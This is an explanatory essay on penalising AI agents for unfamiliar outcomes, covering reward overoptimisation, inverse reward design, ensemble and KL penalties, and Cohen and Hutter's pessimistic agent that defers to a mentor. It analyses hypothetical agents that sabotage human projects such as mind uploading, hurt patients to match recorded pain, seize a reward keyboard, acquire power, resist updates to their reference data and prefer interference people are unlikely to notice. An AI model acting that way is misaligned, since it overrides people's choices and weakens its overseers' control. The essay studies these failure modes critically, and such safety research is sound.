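# When an AI is penalised for unfamiliar outcomes: novelty avoidance, frozen worlds, and whether impact measures help

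## Why designers penalise unfamiliar outcomes, and how the penalty is computed

An unfamiliarity penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's reward that grows as an outcome becomes less like the data the reward was based on. Designers propose it because they can trust an agent's estimate of what people want only in situations similar to those where they checked it. Critics reply that the penalty gives the agent a reason to keep the world familiar, even though people may want things, such as uploading minds or settling space, that resemble nothing in any training set. The strength of this criticism depends on how designers compute the penalty.

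In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, its environment moves from one state to the next, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward. Designers can write down an exact reward for chess, but not for driving well or giving a helpful answer, so for those they write an approximation by hand or fit one to human judgements. The intended reward is what the designers want the agent to achieve, and the learned reward is the approximation it works from. A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike the data the learned reward came from.

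### Why strong optimisation finds the errors

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind this. The extremal one matters most here. Worlds where a measure takes extreme values may differ greatly from the ordinary worlds where people saw it track the goal. Sometimes the fitted relationship was too simple all along, like a straight line that matches a gentle curve over a short stretch but misses badly further out. In other cases the relationship itself changes past some boundary, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register and the readings come out too low.

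An agent that optimises a learned reward is much more likely to choose a badly misjudged plan than one that chooses at random. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good, and the learned reward is off by at most one point on 990 ordinary plans but by up to fifty points, in either direction, on ten bizarre ones. An agent that picks at random will probably pick an ordinary plan, but one that picks the highest score will almost certainly pick a bizarre plan, because the error has inflated its score.

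*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human-driven ones. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which is sensible because the two go together in ordinary human driving. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. The intended reward fell from about −2,280 under human-like driving to about −57,380. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the data that made speed look like a good measure contained almost no evidence about what happens when cars do.

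Language models go wrong more gradually. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers and then train the language model to score highly on it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) write in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the learned reward usually keeps rising, while quality by the intended standard rises for a while and then often falls.

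### The robot and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known illustration of a remedy. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where it can. She writes a reward that yields good routes on the map she has in mind, which is 70% dirt and 30% grass. In one version, the reward is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot then operates on a map that is 5% lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value or none, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight across it.

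The remedy is to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. The robot assumes that she wrote something which produces good behaviour, by her own standard, on the map she had in mind. Each candidate for the intended reward is a set of weights w on features of the terrain, and the robot assigns it a probability:

P(w | Alice's reward, training map) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ is the average mix of features that a robot following Alice's reward would meet on the training map, β is how good a designer the robot takes her to be, and Z(w) corrects for candidates that would make every route look good. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero. A candidate that heavily penalises lava therefore fits the evidence exactly as well as one that rewards it. The robot becomes fairly sure about dirt and grass but remains very unsure about lava.

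The robot draws a sample of the reward functions that are still plausible and chooses the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. This rule is called pessimism. Averaging the reward functions instead would amount to planning with a single one, their mean, and would ignore how much they disagree. In a decent sample, at least one reward function makes lava terrible, so the route across it gets a terrible worst score and the robot goes around. It has learned only that Alice's reward is no guide there, not that lava is bad.

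The planner can take the worst case once for a whole route or separately at every step. The step-by-step version is more conservative, but it was more reliable in preliminary tests. The planner also needs a zero point, because rewards are meaningful only by comparison. If the starting state counts as zero under every candidate reward function, the robot tries to stay where it is when the candidates disagree widely. Setting the zero at the average features of the training map worked best in those tests, and it makes an unsure robot head back towards terrain like that in its training.

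Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a harder version in which the robot had no lava detector and received only fifty raw numbers for each patch of ground. The robot still largely kept off the lava when Alice's reward was computed directly from those numbers, but did noticeably worse when the reward was computed from a terrain classifier's output. The researchers say the main limitation is that the same planner would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

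### The formula and four ways to fill it in

Most proposals of this kind fit one template, for a state s and an action a:

penalised score = R(s, a) − λ · U(s, a)

R is the learned reward, U measures unfamiliarity, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If R never differs from the intended reward by more than U, then R − U never exceeds the intended reward, so an agent that maximises R − U is maximising a lower bound on the intended reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, prove a similar result for agents that learn from a fixed log of past experience. Their U covers errors in the agent's model of how the world responds, whereas the lava robot's uncertainty is about the reward. The guarantee holds only if U never understates the error, and in practice they estimate U by rules of thumb.

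The weight λ has to be chosen carefully, because the formula doesn't give the right value in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports a test on data from a walking robot. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in its own simulated experience by exploiting mistakes in the simulation. At 2.0 or more, it stayed in well-known regions and became overly conservative. A value of 1.0 worked.

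The simplest choice of U is low probability. Designers fit a probability distribution p to the training states and set U(s) = −log p(s). A state with a probability of one in a hundred gets a penalty of 4.6, and one in a million gets 13.8. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses log p(s) as an agent's entire reward in some experiments and adds it to a task reward in others. A related measure uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and counts whatever the network fails to rebuild as unfamiliar. In a forum thread titled *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, one contributor imagines a factory robot that opens an emergency exit, encounters daylight that its autoencoder can't compress, and comes to a controlled stop. Another replies that a new machine on the factory floor, with some AI of its own, might compress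 well and still create a situation the robot wasn't trained for. I think the reply is right and applies to any measure based on appearances.

The second common choice is disagreement within an ensemble. Developers train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points, and U is the variance of their scores. The models tend to agree near the data but can diverge sharply away from it. The method fails when the models make the same mistake, because the variance is then low even though the scores are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment in which Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between an ensemble's uncertainty and its error, partly because every member came from the same underlying language model.

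The lava planner replaces R with the lowest score from a set of reward functions. This is equivalent to setting λ = 1 and letting U be the gap between the average score and the lowest. The method has no weight to tune, but it makes the planner very cautious.

These rules can give very different scores. Suppose ten reward models score one answer, eight at +1 and two at −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.64. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives the answer a score of 0.28, which is still positive, while the worst-case rule gives it −1. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives both rules from a single expression, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where a larger β lets an imagined adversary shift the odds less towards the low scores. (This β is unrelated to Alice's.) A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores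 follow a bell curve, the expression equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If they don't, the variance rule can penalise too heavily. With λ = 3, it scores the answer in this example at −1.32, lower than any of the ten models did.

The last measure, KL divergence, compares policies. It takes a reference policy π_ref, often the system as it stood before reward training, and measures how far the agent's choices depart from it in a given state:

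U(s) = Σ π(a|s) · log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)], summed over actions a

An action that the agent favours but the reference policy almost never takes adds a lot to the penalty. This penalty is standard in RLHF, though it reduces performance somewhat when developers set it high.

### Scoring what the agent does, or what the world looks like

A KL penalty scores the agent's behaviour by comparing its choice with the reference policy's choice in the same state, regardless of how that state came about. If the neighbours put up a machine nobody has seen before, the penalty applies only if the agent responds in an unusual way. A penalty of −log p(s) scores the state of the world instead, so if the machine is part of the state, the penalty applies at every step while the machine stands there, whoever built it.

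Ensembles and worst-case rules can penalise unfamiliar outputs from the agent or unfamiliar states of the world, depending on what the reward models take as input. Coste and colleagues' reward models score a model's answer to a prompt, which is the agent's own output. The lava robot's candidate reward models score terrain, which is part of the world, but only the robot's position changes on that map, so the difference has no visible effect. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in single-answer chat, penalising unusual actions is equivalent to penalising unusual state-action pairs. Experiments of these kinds can't show how an agent would respond to changes that other people make.

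A penalty on unfamiliar states can catch harmful drift that a penalty on unfamiliar actions misses. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a controller that gives insulin to diabetic patients under a learned reward that prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy can stay close to the reference policy at every step, giving slightly less insulin each time, and still move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In their results, the KL penalty on actions kept performance from collapsing but did not improve on the reference policy, while penalties on the states and actions visited improved on it substantially. Because a penalty on states depends on where the patient ends up, it would also apply to an unfamiliar state that somebody else had caused.

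Berseth and colleagues built environments where disturbances come from outside the agent. Their agents, rewarded only for familiarity, learned to clear rows in Tetris, dodge fireballs in the video game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid on its pedestal while objects flew at it. This behaviour is useful in those games, and it consists of cancelling changes the agent didn't start. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had already warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an agent penalised for distance from an initial state would resist natural change and the actions of other agents.

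The distinction also affects the no-op, the action of doing nothing, which designers often want as a safe default. Under a world-state penalty, an agent that does nothing can still be penalised, because the world may become unfamiliar anyway. Under a KL penalty, the penalty for doing nothing depends on how often the reference policy does nothing, so it can be high if that is rare. Doing nothing can also be harmful. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. To measure an agent's effects, they suggest comparing its course with that of a policy known to be safe, even if not the best at the task, rather than with doing nothing. This point of comparison is called a baseline.

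Finally, designers must decide whether to fix or update the reference distribution, the body of situations or behaviour that counts as familiar. If it is fixed, anything that first appears after the data ends will always count as unfamiliar, however ordinary it becomes to the people living with it. Berseth and colleagues update theirs after every step. They describe a robot in changeable weather that builds a shelter. Building takes the robot through unfamiliar states, but the inside of the shelter soon becomes the place most familiar to it. Updating lets the agent accept change, but it also lets the agent's own behaviour affect what counts as normal. The contributor with the factory robot would add new cases to the training data only when people authorise each one. Otherwise the robot could freeze at the open door, train on the view outside, and then continue walking.

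## The objection: a penalty on novelty gives the agent a second goal

An agent with an unfamiliarity penalty chooses actions to increase a single number, R − λU, where R is the learned reward and U measures how unfamiliar the outcome is. Losing ten points because an outcome is harmful affects its choices in the same way as losing ten points because the outcome is new. The agent therefore has a second goal, keeping the world familiar, and λ sets how much reward it will give up to achieve it.

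A person who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous leaves it alone, but she doesn't destroy every mushroom of that kind in the forest to stop others from eating them. A penalty on unfamiliar states of the world can give an agent reason to do both, because its score falls no matter who eats the mushroom.

A penalty on novelty can have three separate effects, though some penalties produce only one or two. The agent may decline to bring about something new and good. It may steer the world towards conditions that are familiar but worse. It may also stop other people from creating anything new, which is outright interference.

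### Uploading, with numbers

Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer, which then runs it. Suppose that people want this, that it would be good for them, and that the learned reward reflects this accurately. Uploading has an intended reward of 100 and an unfamiliarity of 30, and the designers have set λ at 10. The agent scores it at 100 − 10 × 30 = −200. Leaving the world as it is scores 0, so the agent refuses to help. It would agree only if λ were below about 3.3. Because the learned reward is accurate, the penalty alone causes the wrong choice. The same calculation applies to settling other planets, or to anything else that is both valuable and unlike the data.

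When the agent refuses, people lose its help, but they can still go ahead without it or use a less cautious system. The third effect removes those options.

Suppose people will upload themselves with probability 0.4 if the agent does nothing. Under a penalty on world states, doing nothing has an expected score of 0.4 × (−200) + 0.6 × 0 = −80. Now suppose an action reliably prevents uploading but lowers the agent's score by c, whether by neglecting its assigned task, causing harm that reduces the learned reward, or in some other way. That action scores −c, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing whenever c is below 80. Cutting the probability from 0.4 to 0.1 would still raise the expected score by 60, before subtracting any such loss. More generally, if λU is greater than R, the agent will accept a loss of up to p(λU − R) to prevent a change that would otherwise happen with probability p.

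Doing nothing scored +40 under the intended reward. An agent whose efforts at prevention bring that score to −79 therefore leaves people 119 points worse off than an idle agent would have.

The penalty's mathematical guarantee still holds, because the penalised score is a lower bound on the intended reward for both options. Doing nothing has a penalised score of −80 and a true value of +40. Prevention that lowers the reward by 79 has a penalised score and a true value of −79. The agent picks prevention because its lower bound is higher, as its designers asked, even though its true value is 119 lower than that of doing nothing.

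A penalty on the agent's own actions gives a different result. If idleness is normal for the reference policy, the agent incurs no penalty for doing nothing, and the 0.4 chance of uploading adds 40 to its score. Sabotage would forfeit the 40 and also incur a penalty, assuming the reference policy doesn't sabotage anything. *Conservative concept* describes a restriction of this kind, in which an AI that can fly plans to move a box along the ground because the training examples did it that way. The restriction applies only to the agent's means, so it gives the agent no reason to stop anyone else from flying.

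An action penalty doesn't rule out interference altogether. A reward model trained only on people with bodies might mistakenly give uploaded people a score of −50, and that error would give the agent a reason to oppose uploading even with no penalty on world states. If the reference policy is that of an office assistant, filing complaints and holding up approvals are familiar actions, so the agent could obstruct uploading that way while incurring almost no penalty.

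The closest published account of an AI that keeps the world from changing is in Arbital's *Low impact*, which discusses a related design. The agent is penalised for making the world differ from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing (a "null action"). *Low impact* uses the name "stasis incentives" for the case of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that edits its programmers so that they behave exactly as they would have without it. In another case, the AGI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state.

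These agents compare the world with a course of events, whereas an unfamiliarity penalty compares it with training data. The unfamiliarity penalty does worse in the uploading case. If people would have invented uploading anyway, then uploading is part of what follows from the null action, and an agent using that comparison has no reason to stop them, whereas an agent that compares the world with old data does have a reason.

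### The surgeon who keeps patients in pain

An agent can also accept something new and then spoil it. In *Research projects*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong mentions a super-surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep pain after operations at the usual level.

In the fuller version of his example, an AI learns to treat cancer from records of human surgeries, each scored by how few cancerous cells remained. It can imitate the surgeons and use a scalpel. It can use a laser, which removes the growth more thoroughly. Or it can dissolve the patient in acid, which leaves no cancerous cells. The laser and the acid both depart from the data and score well, so the AI needs some way to tell them apart.

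It looks at what else went along with successful operations. Those patients lived for years afterwards and thanked the surgeon. Because they lived longer, they also paid more tax and more often developed dementia. They complained more about pain, since patients who had just heard that their operation had failed complained about other things. The method works so far, because an AI that maximises its score while keeping all these features near their usual levels rejects the acid and may choose the laser.

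But laser patients feel less pain than the patients in the records. The AI can cause some pain to match the recorded levels, and it can keep the risk of dementia from falling. It can also prod patients to thank it and to fill in their tax returns.

We can calculate the size of the incentive from the −log p penalty. Suppose a fifth of the patients in the records reported pain of six out of ten, and one in a thousand reported two. The penalty is then 1.6 for pain of six and 6.9 for pain of two. With λ at 1, the surgeon gains 5.3 points by hurting the patient enough to raise their pain from two to six, and will do so unless the learned reward subtracts more than that for pain. The learned reward in this story counts cancerous cells and subtracts nothing for pain.

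The same penalty can lead the agent to undo improvements people have already made. Suppose a town has replaced its buses with a better system that is newer than the agent's data. The new system has a learned reward of 20 and an unfamiliarity of 3, so with λ at 10 it scores −10. The old buses had a reward of 5 and no unfamiliarity, so they score 5. The agent would gain 15 points by bringing them back.

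A fixed λ sets a rate of exchange, so a large enough benefit outweighs the penalty. Worst-case rules can lack such a rate. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong considers an agent that maximises the minimum over several things people may value. If one of them is already below zero, the agent will let the total of the others fall to just above zero, however high it was, for a tiny chance of raising the one below zero. He calls the amount it would give up "potentially unbounded".

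### What makes the motive stronger

The figure of 80 came from scoring uploading only once. Most reinforcement learning agents add up rewards over many steps, and an uploaded society would be unfamiliar at every one of them. If the same figures apply to each year and the agent weights each year at 90% of the one before, a permanent uploaded future scores −200 / (1 − 0.9) = −2,000. A 0.4 chance of that future makes lasting prevention worth 800, or 8,000 if the yearly weighting is 99%. Prevention worth this much can outweigh the penalty for a single drastic intervention that ends the technology for good.

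A longer horizon also gives other people more time to act. A 5% chance of uploading each year comes to about 40% over ten years and 92% over fifty. An agent scored only on what happens before one conversation ends has no motive of this kind.

A fixed reference distribution strengthens the agent's motive to prevent change as the data ages, at least if the penalty keeps growing with distance from the data. Suppose some feature of society follows a bell curve in the data. Its −log p penalty rises with the square of the distance from the average, as d²/2 when d is in standard deviations. Moving from one to two standard deviations adds 1.5 to the penalty, while moving from nine to ten adds 9.5, more than six times as much. So as society moves further from the data, the agent has a stronger reason to stop or reverse ordinary change, even though the change has become no more dangerous.

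Other measures level off, because reward models that can only give scores between −1 and +1 can only disagree up to a limit. Once every available future is close to that limit, the penalty is about the same for all of them and no longer affects the choice. Arbital describes the equivalent failure in an impact penalty that counts how many things an action affects. A very capable agent may realise that each of its actions slightly affects everything within reach. Every action then incurs the maximum penalty, and the agent behaves as if there were no penalty. Tests on a weaker version with a simpler model of the world might not reveal this. An out-of-date reference distribution can therefore produce an agent that fights change or one that the penalty doesn't restrain, depending on how the measure behaves far from the data.

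A longer horizon made the agent with a fixed reference distribution more obstructive, but it can make an agent whose reference is updated more willing to accept uploading. Suppose the unfamiliarity of uploading halves each year as people get used to it, while the benefit stays at 100 a year. The yearly penalties are 300, 150, 75 and so on, and never add up to more than 600. Without discounting, uploading loses about 81 points over five years but gains about 9 over six. This result holds only if the agent scores later years by the reference distribution as it will be then. If it scores them by today's, it has a reason to stop its developers from updating the distribution, since the update would lead it to accept changes that it now counts as losses.

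The more power the agent has, the more likely it is to act on this motive. If its best attempt to prevent uploading has a 1% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.8 points, and almost any drawback will deter it. If the chance is 90%, the attempt is worth 72. An assistant that can only argue might therefore do nothing, while a system with the same penalty that also ran laboratories and supply chains might shut a project down. The agent also has a reason to gain power. If ten novelties would each lose it 80 points, the means to block all ten are worth 800. Arbital raises a related possibility for impact penalties: an agent that plans across several tasks may try to influence its programmers to choose tasks with a lower penalty.

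### Would a frozen world count as familiar?

One reply is that a world frozen in this way would itself be unprecedented, because no society in any training set has had an AI that blocks each new technology as it appears. A penalty on unprecedented worlds should therefore apply to this one too, and the agent should leave people alone.

In the uploading example, the reply can hold even if prevention leads to a world much less unfamiliar than uploading. Suppose prevention lowers the agent's score only through the unfamiliarity, V, of the resulting world. Prevention then scores −10V, against −80 for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing if V is greater than 8, about a quarter of the unfamiliarity of uploading. If people were certain to upload, doing nothing would score −200 and V would have to exceed 20. Whether a frozen world reaches these thresholds depends on the features that the penalty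 measures.

A measure fitted to daily snapshots of traffic, housing, hospital admissions and energy use can miss an AI that quietly blocks new technology. If people go on commuting and falling ill as before, each day can match the data and V is close to zero, even though nothing ever develops. Arbital mentions that a naive impact measure might have its minimum where all matter in the universe is frozen, but the snapshot measure would detect that, because people in the data move about.

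Designers could add rates of change to the features. Suppose the data shows an average of fifty new kinds of product a year, with a standard deviation of ten. A year with none is five standard deviations below average, which adds a penalty of 12.5, enough to deter the agent from halting innovation completely. But the agent can still block uploading and keep the count at fifty by encouraging trivial products. This is the surgeon's solution again, except that the agent maintains the usual number of inventions rather than the usual amount of pain.

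The designers might instead count the agent's own interference as a feature. Open sabotage by an AI would then look very strange. But bans, slow permits and funding cuts are common in human history, so an intervention that resembles one of these may get a V of only 2 or 3. The penalty would then favour interference that people are unlikely to notice.

Measuring surprise doesn't obviously help. In the forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, the contributor who discusses the factory robot also proposes that a machine should predict what its sensors will report next, allowing for its own actions, and shut down if its errors over time become unusually large. But an agent that keeps the world still can predict it very well, so by this test the frozen world would be more familiar than the ordinary one.

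A measure applied to whole histories could in principle detect a century without development. But twenty years of data contain no example of a normal century, so the designers would have to extrapolate to estimate how strange a century without change and a century of free development would each be. The agent's behaviour would depend on which estimate was higher.

The reply therefore works against only some penalties. For it to work reliably, the measure would have to represent something like "people no longer decide what happens to them" as a feature of the world, and fitting a distribution to data doesn't guarantee that. A critic in the same thread makes the general point about compression that a network may not understand a situation the way people do, even if the data covers everything the network can represent.

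### The complaint that such formulas are "syntactic"

In *Research projects*, Armstrong discusses Victoria Krakovna's work on preventing side effects and objects that this whole family of methods is too "syntactic", because each relies on a mathematical formula that encodes "don't move too far from a baseline". He wants a more "semantic" method that works out which side effects people want and how much each one matters. In his examples, an agent should leave a customer's sushi on a conveyor belt but take a vase off one before it smashes, because people want different things from sushi and vases.

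He is criticising impact measures, but his complaint applies at least as well to unfamiliarity penalties, because −log p(s) is the same for a cure and a plague that are equally rare.

The difficulty for Armstrong is that designers who could tell an agent which changes are good would have little need for the penalty. Arbital makes this point about low impact. If an AI cures cancer, its designers want to allow people to notice that they are well and the population to rise, but they don't want to allow a cure that replicates itself and consumes the biosphere. If they can separate these consequences only by saying which are acceptable, they lose the simplicity that made "low impact" more attractive than "low badness". Arbital leaves open whether some more abstract distinction would work.

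Armstrong looks for a middle course, in which the agent learns from what typically happens. People usually eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts, so frequency is some evidence of value. However, he expects the first version to be far too conservative, and he introduces the surgeon example at this point. Pain after surgery is also typical, so the example is as much a problem for his own proposal as for the formulas he criticises. He plans to reduce the conservatism in a later step.

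Armstrong still favours some caution about strange futures. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), he proposes an "automatic penalty" for situations where the ideas behind a strong preference no longer go together. One example is a race of willing slaves, where people's usual reasons for condemning slavery no longer all support the same judgement. Armstrong accepts that the penalty builds "status quo bias" into the agent's picture of what people want, and thinks this is justified. Other preferences can override the penalty. He points out that the ideas once associated with sexuality have already separated, and that people may be quite content with the result on reflection.

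This penalty depends on moral ambiguity, so it would treat uploading and space travel differently than a penalty on rarity would. *Models of preferences in distant situations* recommends avoiding a world of "very lossy uploads", copies that seem similar to the original people but aren't identical, because human flourishing might have been lost entirely. A world with spaceships and uploads but the same morality as today's isn't morally ambiguous, and Armstrong sees no need to avoid it. An agent with a −log p penalty might score both worlds at −200. To tell them apart, it would need to know what people care about in a person, and the simple formula was meant to work without that semantic knowledge.

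A commenter on the 2019 proposal offers a more general defence of guessing low. An agent that is good at maximising will bring about whatever situation it rates highest, so if it greatly overrates one bad situation among many, it will bring that one about. If it underrates a good situation, people lose an opportunity but suffer no disaster. Overrating is therefore the more harmful error, and a doubtful estimate should be revised downwards.

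This argument is good if the agent only chooses among its own projects, because it assumes that the agent leaves low-scoring situations alone. Under a penalty on world states, a low score also gives the agent a reason to act against anyone who is about to cause such a situation, so underrating uploading by 300 points can lead it to close the laboratory.

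## The case for pessimism with a human in charge

An AI that refuses to help with mind uploading does limited damage if people remain free to upload themselves. Some researchers defend novelty avoidance for this reason. They want the first powerful AI systems to take only actions that have a precedent and to leave unprecedented ones to people. Once people have tried something and seen how it turned out, the AI can help them do more of it.

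This plan appeals to designers because they would need to foresee very little. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that designers who could define every bad outcome could program an agent to avoid them all, but nobody can do that for a complex environment. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a related point in a comment on a forum post of the same title by the paper's first author (michaelcohen, 2020). Shah writes that preventing an existential catastrophe in some sense only requires that AI systems don't do crazy, high-impact things in new situations.

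Cohen and Hutter's agent hands some of its decisions to a mentor (a person or a trusted policy), who chooses the action. They prefer this to relying on a supervisor who steps in when the AI goes wrong, because a supervisor may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, even if he would never have stumbled into it himself.

### How the pessimistic agent decides

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a collection of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the history so far. Unlike the lava robot, which was unsure only about what Alice wanted, this agent can also be unsure how the world works. It gives every model a starting weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight at the expense of the others.

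A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent ranks its models by weight and keeps them, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds β. If five models have weights of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, the agent keeps one model when β is 0.5, two at 0.8, three at 0.9 and four at 0.98.

The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

π^β = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M^β of V(π, ν) ]

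M^β is the set of models the agent has kept. V(π, ν) is the future reward that model ν predicts for policy π, with later rewards given less weight and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

An agent that plans this way rarely experiments, so it needs another way to learn. Designers could force it to explore, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter found in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that exploring could destroy or incapacitate the agent. An asymptotically optimal agent is certain to approach the best possible performance, and Cohen and Hutter cite the result as showing that such a guarantee precludes safe behaviour.

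The mentor supplies the missing experience. The agent keeps a second collection of models, which predict what the mentor would do, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor, who acts instead. Suppose the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with a probability of 15%. It always defers if every policy open to it has a worst-case value of exactly zero.

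### The keyboard in Oxford

Cohen's forum post gives an informal example in which operators in Oxford type in the agent's rewards. In one world-model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. The two models predict the same rewards as long as the operators control the keyboard, but an agent that trusts the second model has a reason to seize the keyboard.

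Suppose the keyboard model has a weight of 90% and the satisfaction model 10%, with these predicted values:

| Plan | Keyboard model | Satisfaction model | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Seize the keyboard | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.05 |

An agent that maximises the average across its models seizes the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 keeps both models and does the job. If β is 0.85, it keeps only the keyboard model, so its worst case for seizing the keyboard is 1.00. Pessimism therefore protects people only if β is high enough for the agent to keep a model that represents their objection.

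More experience of ordinary work won't change these weights, because both models predict the same rewards for it. The agent could find out which model is right by seizing the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter note that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from this experiment, whereas the pessimistic agent has no reason to run it.

### The theorem about precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result covers any event that a program could recognise from the agent's history up to and including its latest action, such as the agent having pressed a red button or everyone probably being about to die. By setting β close enough to 1, the designers can make the probability that the agent never takes the action that first causes the event as close to 1 as they like. If the event does happen, the mentor will probably have taken the action that first caused it.

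The proof uses a hypothetical model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. No evidence from before the event can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed until then. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. With β high enough, the hypothetical model therefore probably stays among those the agent keeps. Any policy that would cause the event at once then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either finds a policy with a higher worst-case value or, if every policy is at zero, the mentor takes over.

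The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(twin)

where w(twin) is the twin's starting weight. Suppose the true model starts at one in a thousand and the twin has a thousandth of that, or one in a million. To keep the risk below 1%, designers would need β to be 0.99999999. They can lower this figure by letting the mentor take all the early steps while the agent learns. If the true model's weight rises close to 1 in that time, the twin's rises to about one in a thousand, and a β of 0.99999 is enough.

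The theorem mainly assumes that the agent's models include both the real world and the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure that the twin is included by admitting every world-model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can recognise within slightly tighter limits. Designers therefore don't have to define the catastrophe, but they need some idea of how complicated a definition would be, because more complicated events require a higher β.

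The guarantee applies to the last action before an event, so it may not cover a harmless-looking step today that leads to disaster next year. Cohen replies that "taking an action that will probably lead to the disaster" is also an event, and happens as soon as the agent acts. But recognising that event requires predicting a year ahead, so the event may be too complicated for the theorem to cover.

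### The theorem about performance

An agent could respect every precedent by doing nothing useful, so Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, their agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's would, while the chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the real world is among the world-models, that the mentor's actual policy is among the mentor-models, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount.

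If the mentor could do much better than the agent, the agent would keep deferring. It would keep seeing the results of the mentor's choices until all its remaining models predicted them accurately. The worst-case value of acting like the mentor would then be close to the true value, and the agent could act that way without asking.

The result sets no deadline for matching the mentor, and it compares the two from whatever situation the agent is in. If the agent has ruined its own prospects, it only has to match what the mentor could earn from the same position, so the result offers little reassurance without the safety theorem. The agent can also keep deferring to the mentor indefinitely, even as the probability of deferring falls to zero. If that probability were 1/t at step t, the agent would defer about seven times in the first thousand steps and fourteen in the first million, and the total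 would keep growing.

The agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who flips a fair coin at every step, with a reward of 1 for choosing heads and 0.5 for choosing tails. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β, so an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the coin isn't fair. A mentor acting alone would probably never have caused that. Yet the safety theorem implies that, with β high enough, the mentor probably makes the flip that convinces the observer. The agent's earlier choices bring the event within one flip and an ordinary choice by the mentor then completes it, so it would matter little who made the last move if the event were a disaster.

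### How much pessimism is enough

Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. A more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and might never become much better than a human. Shah goes further and says that with β that high, the agent may always defer. This is compatible with the performance theorem, because the chance of deferring could stay near 100% for a thousand years and still fall to zero afterwards.

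In the paper's appendix, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could still outperform people. They tentatively suggest that humans "very often" overlook patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real on the evidence available to them. An agent with β at 0.99 should be able to exploit those patterns. But in the example above, the safety bound required a β of 0.99999 even after a long apprenticeship, and patterns that certain are much harder to find. The agent may be safer than the bound implies, but nobody has shown that one value of β makes it both safe and useful.

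Another difficulty is the assumption that the real world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including practically every world that a computer program could simulate, but then nobody can carry out the calculation. A short list of models is manageable but will probably omit the real world. Cohen suggests replacing the full calculation with an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the plan look bad. He accepts that such approximations might not preserve the safety results.

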